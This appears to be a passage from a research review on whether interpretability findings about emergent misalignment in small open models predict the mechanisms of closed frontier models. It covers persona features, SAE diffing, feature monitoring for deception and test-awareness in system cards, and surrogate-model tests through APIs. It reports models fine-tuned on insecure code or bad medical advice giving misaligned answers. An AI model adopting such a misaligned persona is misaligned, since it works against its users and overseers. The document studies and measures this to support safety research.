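Model size also mattered. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, no more than about 2% of answers were misaligned at any LoRA rank, so a trend line through those two sizes would have missed the effect at 32B. But after full fine-tuning on bad *medical* advice, about 24% of the 7B model's answers and 22% of the 32B model's were misaligned. Whether a small model's results predict a larger model's therefore depends on the training data as well as the mechanism.

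In another experiment, they steered the 7B model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, apparently because training pushed the model harder towards the persona to make up for the steering. Removing the direction after training reduced misalignment in the 32B model from 21% to 10%. Tests of whether a mechanism is necessary in a frontier model should therefore block it in the finished model rather than during training.

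### What agrees at both ends

Very few mechanisms have been studied in both a closed commercial model and open models of this size. The results so far are:

| Question | GPT-4o | Open models, 7B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Can features that predate the harmful training cause misalignment? | yes | yes, in every model tested |
| Does suppressing them reduce it? | yes | often, but the best features for causing it may not work |
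| Does flawed or villainous human-written text cause it? | hardly, unless the model also becomes incoherent | hardly, and many answers become incoherent |
| Does full fine-tuning on insecure code cause it? | yes | almost never in Qwen2.5-32B |
| Did fine-tuning also add new features? | not tested | not tested |

The percentages can't be compared across columns because the researchers used different questions and graders. For example, Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of misalignment than Betley and colleagues, whose thresholds the open-model studies adopted.

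The agreement makes it more credible that small-model results can predict which mechanisms a frontier model has. Someone who had seen only those results could have correctly predicted that GPT-4o would already have persona features before the harmful training and that steering with them would cause misalignment, but not which training data and methods would activate those features. We would expect this if models have similar mechanisms available but differ in which training activates them.

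### Anthropic's evidence

Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku may involve a different mixture of features from pretraining and features created by fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning joined the model's separate concepts of harm into a general "harmful request" feature. An SAE trained only on the base model might show the specific features growing stronger but miss the general one. Lindsey and colleagues inferred this from the structure of the finished model, so Anthropic would need to look for the general feature in the base model to confirm the hypothesis.

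Anthropic researchers proposed a suitable tool in 2024, often called *stage-wise model diffing*. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the researchers start with an SAE for the original model and continue training it on the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model's activations, or both. They then check which features changed most. Because the second SAE starts from the first, each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, which avoids much of the problem of matching features between separately trained SAEs.

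Training the SAE on the new data and the new model separately helps show why a feature changed. If a feature for harmful requests changes direction when the SAE is trained on the original model's activations from the new chats, the chats alone are enough to cause the change. If it changes only when the SAE is trained on the fine-tuned model's activations, fine-tuning is the more likely cause. A changed direction still doesn't prove that the mechanism is new, so the researchers would also have to steer with the old and new versions of the feature.

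### System cards

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals. It covers the features behind destructive actions and how post-training affected what the company calls "transgressive actions".

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, Anthropic trained its SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the reverse of OpenAI's choice. The SAE could represent features that post-training had created by then, but finding a feature in it would not show whether the base model already had that feature. Running the same SAE on the base model's activations, or training a second SAE on the base model, would help determine this.

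*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes how Anthropic sampled transcripts during RL and monitored features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. The company used similar monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. This monitoring can flag a safety problem that isn't obvious from the transcript. But a feature can become more active over a training run either because the model represents the concept more strongly or because the concept comes up more often. To study reuse, Anthropic would need to run every checkpoint on the same text.

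Google DeepMind has released SAEs for its open Gemma models, and Vetter and colleagues used them for two of their four models. These SAEs provide no direct evidence about Google's closed Gemini models, but because they are public, anyone can check a result that depends on them. Google DeepMind's older study of Chinchilla examined a closed model, but only in its finished form.

### How much weight to give these reports

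A developer's report about its own model is often the only direct evidence there is. It also comes from a company with a commercial interest in how its model looks, and few outsiders can repeat the work. These problems affect some conclusions more than others:

1. *The model's size may be secret.* OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4o has, so its result can't go on a trend line. It can still show that a mechanism found in small models also exists in a more capable one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, though, so it is no longer a frontier model.

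2. *The developer chooses what to publish.* Suppose a company examines ten behaviours, finds clear signs of reuse in three and publishes only those. Every published case would support reuse, although the true rate was 30%. Reports that include failures deserve more trust. Wang and colleagues did report some results that don't fit neatly, such as those for human-written data.

3. *"Before" can mean several things.* In the GPT-4o comparison, "before" was the finished chat model and "after" was a narrowly fine-tuned copy. The study therefore says little about how post-training turned the base model into ChatGPT, even though the SAE came from the base model.

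4. *The checkpoint may not be the released model.* A feature in a snapshot from post-training could become stronger, weaker or irrelevant by the end. A report is more useful if it repeats the main test on the released version.

5. *Outsiders can often repeat the method but not the result.* The open-model studies show that the approach works on models anyone can inspect. They make the GPT-4o finding more believable, but they can't reveal a mistake in OpenAI's own data or SAE.

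A single report that includes interventions and controls is therefore strong evidence that something *can* happen in a large model, but weak evidence about how often it happens. The GPT-4o study provides this kind of strong evidence for persona features. A similar report on a behaviour from ordinary post-training would help answer the reuse question more than several more reports on emergent misalignment.

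Outside evaluators could remove some of these doubts if they had the right access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on external testing, but that term can cover anything from sending prompts to running experiments on activations. To check a claim about reuse, evaluators would need to patch and steer both the base and released models, and to choose for themselves which behaviours to test.

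## Test the inference through a closed model's API

Someone with only API access to a closed model can't patch or steer it, but they can change a prompt and see how the answer changes. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model. In both cases, an outsider can do the same to an open surrogate and compare how the two models respond.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried this with changes to prompts. They compared eleven models: four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most of their experiments use BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions about short passages. The models had to answer each question with "true" or "false".

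### Reading log-odds through an API

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The model calculates these from its final activation, z. Every token t in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers, u_t, and the token's score is z · u_t (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). To make all the probabilities add up to 1, the model subtracts the same amount, C, from every score:

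log P(t) = z · u_t − C

An outsider can't work out C, because it depends on the scores of all the tokens and the API returns only a few (19 in this study). But C disappears when they subtract one log-probability from another:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

This difference, ℓ, is the *log-odds*. It measures how far the final activation lies in the "true" direction, v. For example, if "true" has a probability of 80% and "false" has 10%, then ℓ = ln(80/10) = 2.08. The outsider never learns z or v, but ℓ still measures the model's internal state along one of the thousands of dimensions of z. The researchers added up the probabilities of several spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE", so the match with a single direction is approximate.

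To find out what an answer depends on, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. The resulting change is the sentence's *attribution*:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence)

If deleting a sentence leaves "true" and "false" at 40% each, ℓ falls from 2.08 to 0, so the attribution is 2.08. With white-box access, a researcher can also split the attribution into factors, where Δz is the change in the final activation:

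Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

A deletion can therefore change the activation a lot without affecting the answer, if the change is at right angles to v.

### Four kinds of fidelity

*Surrogate fidelity* is how well a measurement on a surrogate, S, predicts a measurement on a target model, T. Chlenski and colleagues score it with r², the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in one set of measurements that a linear fit to the other explains.

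| Type of fidelity | What it compares | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | log-odds for each prompt | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | API for both |
| Attribution | effect of each deletion | r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | API for both |
| Mechanistic | an internal measurement, such as the size of the activation change | r²(‖Δz_S‖, ‖Δz_T‖) | weights of both |
| Cross-level | the surrogate's attention to each sentence, α, and the target's attributions | r²(α_S, Δℓ_T) | weights of the surrogate, API for the target |

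The mechanistic category also includes r² for the direction of the activation change, cos(Δz, v), and for attention. These measurements come from only five models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, because the researchers used the three largest Llamas through an API.

The median results for BoolQ were:

| Comparison | r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction fidelity) | .718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence (attribution fidelity) | .451 |
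| Effect of deleting a single word | .168 |
| Attention to each sentence | .904 |
| Size of the activation change | .843 |
| Direction of the activation change | .201 |
| One model's attention against another's deletion effects | .002 |

Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences but use them differently.

The .002 makes attention look slightly worse than it is, because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effect, attention accounted for 20% of the variation in its size. On only the sentences from the passage, the size of the activation change in the surrogate accounted for 42%.

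Random variation explains almost none of the disagreement in attributions. The researchers ran every model five more times and found that the noise would still have allowed an r² of at least .913 for any pair. But some of the r² of .451 has little to do with the content of the sentences. Deleting the question moves most models away from their answers, which creates agreement between any two of them. When the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers from both models, an r² of .175 remained. The comparison is cleaner with only sentences from the passage, where r² is .404 and falls to .017 after shuffling.

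### Holding the correct answer fixed

Much of the difference between .718 and .451 exists because BoolQ mixes questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Two models that are usually right will both have high log-odds on the first group and low on the second. The distance between the groups produces a high r² even if the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated within each group.

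Suppose two models each have log-odds of 4 or 6 on every "true" question and −4 or −6 on every "false" one. If the four combinations of values are equally common within each group, r² is 0.92 over all the questions. But it is 0 among the "true" questions alone, because knowing one model's log-odds doesn't help to predict the other's. An attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant that depends only on the correct answer cancels out.

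The real results follow this pattern:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", and both models are right | .214 | .559 |
| "False", and both models are right | .197 | .508 |

The reversal in the last two rows partly comes from how the questions were selected. When only questions that both models answered correctly are kept, all the log-odds in a group have the same sign, which narrows their range and tends to lower the correlation. The models in these rows agree on every answer by definition, so the reversal doesn't mean that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

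This weakens the paper's claim that models often give the same answer for different reasons. But it doesn't make the attributions agree any better, and more than half of their variation is still unexplained. Prediction fidelity over all the questions is also a good way to choose a surrogate. Ranking the 55 pairs of models by prediction fidelity closely matched ranking them by attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of .94). Median attribution fidelity was only slightly higher for models from the same family (.489) than for models from different families (.439).

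### Using Qwen to explain GPT-4o

An average over thousands of questions doesn't show which individual explanations to trust. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell from the surrogate alone, using Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o:

1. For each sentence in the passage, calculate how much it supports Qwen's own answer. This is the attribution if Qwen answered "true", and the attribution with its sign reversed if Qwen answered "false".
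2. Take the highest value as the question's *support*. If Qwen's log-odds are 5, and deleting one sentence lowers them to 1 while deleting any other leaves them near 5, the support is 4.
3. Rank all the questions by support and separate the top third from the rest.
4. Check how often the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also has the largest effect on GPT-4o.

The two models had the same most influential sentence for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the others. In the top third, picking a sentence at random would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question, 63%. Qwen therefore improves on simple word matching, but by less than the 82% suggests.

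The same ranking worked for five other models that the researchers accessed through APIs, with matches of 76% to 86% in the top third. Pairs of these models matched each other 78% of the time on the same questions, so Qwen matched them about as well as they matched each other. Qwen's confidence was not a useful filter, since a model can be very confident without relying on any single sentence. When the researchers ranked the questions by Qwen's confidence, the match was slightly lower in the top third than in the rest.

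Most of the success comes from questions that Qwen answered "true". A passage often states a true claim in one sentence, but a model may answer "false" because the passage never mentions something, and deleting a sentence can't reveal that. The match in the top third fell to between 40% and 49% when one of the closed or hosted models was wrong and Qwen was right. This is a serious weakness for auditing a closed model, because auditors often most want to explain its mistakes.

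### What the study leaves out

These tests all use classification tasks, where the model chooses from a short list of answers. Open-ended writing has no single pair of tokens to compare. Even on BoolQ, the API sometimes left out one of the two answers because the model was nearly certain of the other. The researchers dropped those cases, which made up a quarter of all deletions for a typical pair involving GPT-4.1.

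Deleting part of an input also doesn't intervene on the model's circuits. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it with different mechanisms, or use the same mechanism but give the sentence different weight. High attribution fidelity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared mechanism.

A surrogate that matches a closed model on deletions may not match it on fine-tuning, since even two models from the same developer can respond very differently to new instructions. The researchers also changed the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) on a harder task. GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's log-odds under each prompt were strongly correlated, with an r² of about .84, but the changes in those log-odds from one prompt to another were almost unrelated, with an r² below .1.

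The study excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs don't give users log-probabilities. An outsider could estimate log-odds by asking the same question many times, but this works only when the model's answers vary. If it answers "true" 90% of the time, 100 repetitions give log-odds of about 2.2 with a standard error of 0.33. At 99.9%, 100 repetitions will usually include no "false" answers, so the log-odds can't be calculated.

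The closest the study comes to fine-tuning is a comparison of Qwen's base and Instruct versions on 100 questions. The base models' log-odds stayed near zero at every size, while the Instruct models separated true from false more clearly as they got larger. Post-training may only have connected existing knowledge to the words "true" and "false", since Du and colleagues could already tell true statements from false ones using a base model's activations. Log-odds alone can't distinguish such a connection from a new mechanism.

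### Fine-tuning both models on the same data

A more direct test would use fine-tuning as the intervention. Suppose a researcher trains an open model to agree with users who make false claims about history, and finds through white-box experiments that the training strengthened a direction the model already had. Steering with that direction also makes the model praise bad essays and abandon correct answers when challenged, but it doesn't change the model's answers when the user expresses no opinion.

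If the closed model works the same way, three predictions follow:

- *A few examples are enough.* The researcher would also train both models on a comparison task that the surrogate can learn only through new wiring. If the surrogate gets half of its final change from 30 examples of agreement but needs 1,000 examples on the comparison task, the closed model should also need far fewer for agreement. The exact numbers needn't match, since a stronger model may learn everything faster.
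- *The same other behaviours change.* After training on history alone, the closed model should praise bad essays and abandon correct answers too.
- *The change reverses quickly.* A small number of normal examples should restore the original behaviour, as they did when OpenAI retrained a misaligned GPT-4o.

For yes-or-no questions, the researcher could adapt attribution fidelity to compare the shifts caused by training:

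fine-tuning fidelity = r²(ℓ_after,S − ℓ_before,S, ℓ_after,T − ℓ_before,T)

The score should be calculated separately for questions whose correct answer is "true" and those whose correct answer is "false". Otherwise, training that moves all the "true" questions up and all the "false" ones down would produce a high score even if the models responded differently to individual questions. The shift is also harder to interpret than the effect of a deletion, because fine-tuning can change the direction v as well as the activation z.

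The surrogate and the closed model need similar training, but providers disclose only some details of their fine-tuning methods and limit users' choices. Microsoft uses a low-rank method to fine-tune OpenAI models. For Gemini 2.5, Google Cloud offered adapter sizes from 1 to 16 and left the model's thinking process out of the training. Low-rank and full training had very different side effects in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, so researchers should train the surrogate in several ways. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service that can train models such as Llama 3.1 either in full or with LoRA, a low-rank method, so an outsider wouldn't need their own GPUs.

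The "before" and "after" tests also need to run close together. Gemini gave identical results in all five of Chlenski and colleagues' repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only .925 with those from two months earlier because the service had changed. A copy of the closed model fine-tuned on neutral data and tested the same day would help separate the effect of the training examples from changes to the service.

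Fine-tuning through the API starts from a finished assistant, so the test can't cover the developer's own post-training. For a fair comparison, the open-weight surrogate should also start from its Instruct version.

### Why a match is weak evidence

Even if all three predictions come true, the closed model might have learned a new mechanism, because this could produce the same behaviour as reusing an existing one. "Agree with the user" is a simple rule that fits every training example, and a capable model may be able to learn it from a few dozen examples. The rule isn't limited to history, so the model would also praise bad essays. If learning the rule took only a small change to the weights, a few opposite examples could undo it.

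The two models also learned from the same data, which could have made them behave alike even if one reused a mechanism and the other built a new one.

Suppose that reuse would produce a match 90% of the time, and a quickly learned new rule would produce one 70% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after a match, believe in reuse with a probability of:

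0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%

After a mismatch, the probability would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. With these figures, a failed prediction is more informative than a successful one.

But a real mismatch may occur even when two models have a similar mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B responded differently to full fine-tuning on insecure code even though both have persona features, so someone who saw only their behaviour might have wrongly concluded that they lacked a similar mechanism. If differences in training often hide a shared mechanism, reuse would produce a match less than 90% of the time, and a mismatch would be weaker evidence against reuse.

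The best way to strengthen the test is to look for side effects that couldn't be predicted from a simple rule anyone could read off the training data. One option is to ask people, or another language model, to guess the side effects from the training examples alone, and then count only those that the guessers missed and steering the surrogate revealed. If several of these also appeared in the closed model, the match would be hard to explain by such a rule.

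Characteristic mistakes would be even better evidence. In the letter-counting experiments, a model relying on the shortcut failed where one that had learned to count b's properly would have passed, so the two explanations could be distinguished from behaviour alone. Such a task will be harder to find for a frontier model, which can probably do most simple tasks in several ways.

### Which closed models outsiders can still fine-tune

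OpenAI is phasing out the fine-tuning access this test requires. It stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026, and in July it limited fine-tuning to organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new jobs either. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its API on 14 January, along with their fine-tuned versions.

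Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, plans to keep training available for GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, and to run the fine-tuned versions until 14 October. For GPT-4o, it committed to offering existing customers training only until the end of September 2026 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog post).

In May 2026, Microsoft also made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available with restricted access. This would let an approved customer test predictions about RL as well as supervised fine-tuning, but without log-probabilities they would have to rely on repeated sampling.

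The newest option is supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list as generally available from 20 November 2026. The service also provides intermediate checkpoints, so a single training job can show how quickly the behaviour changes. The same notes announce three Gemini 4 models in November but don't mention fine-tuning for any of them. An outsider can therefore run the test on a recent closed model, but probably not on Google's most capable one.
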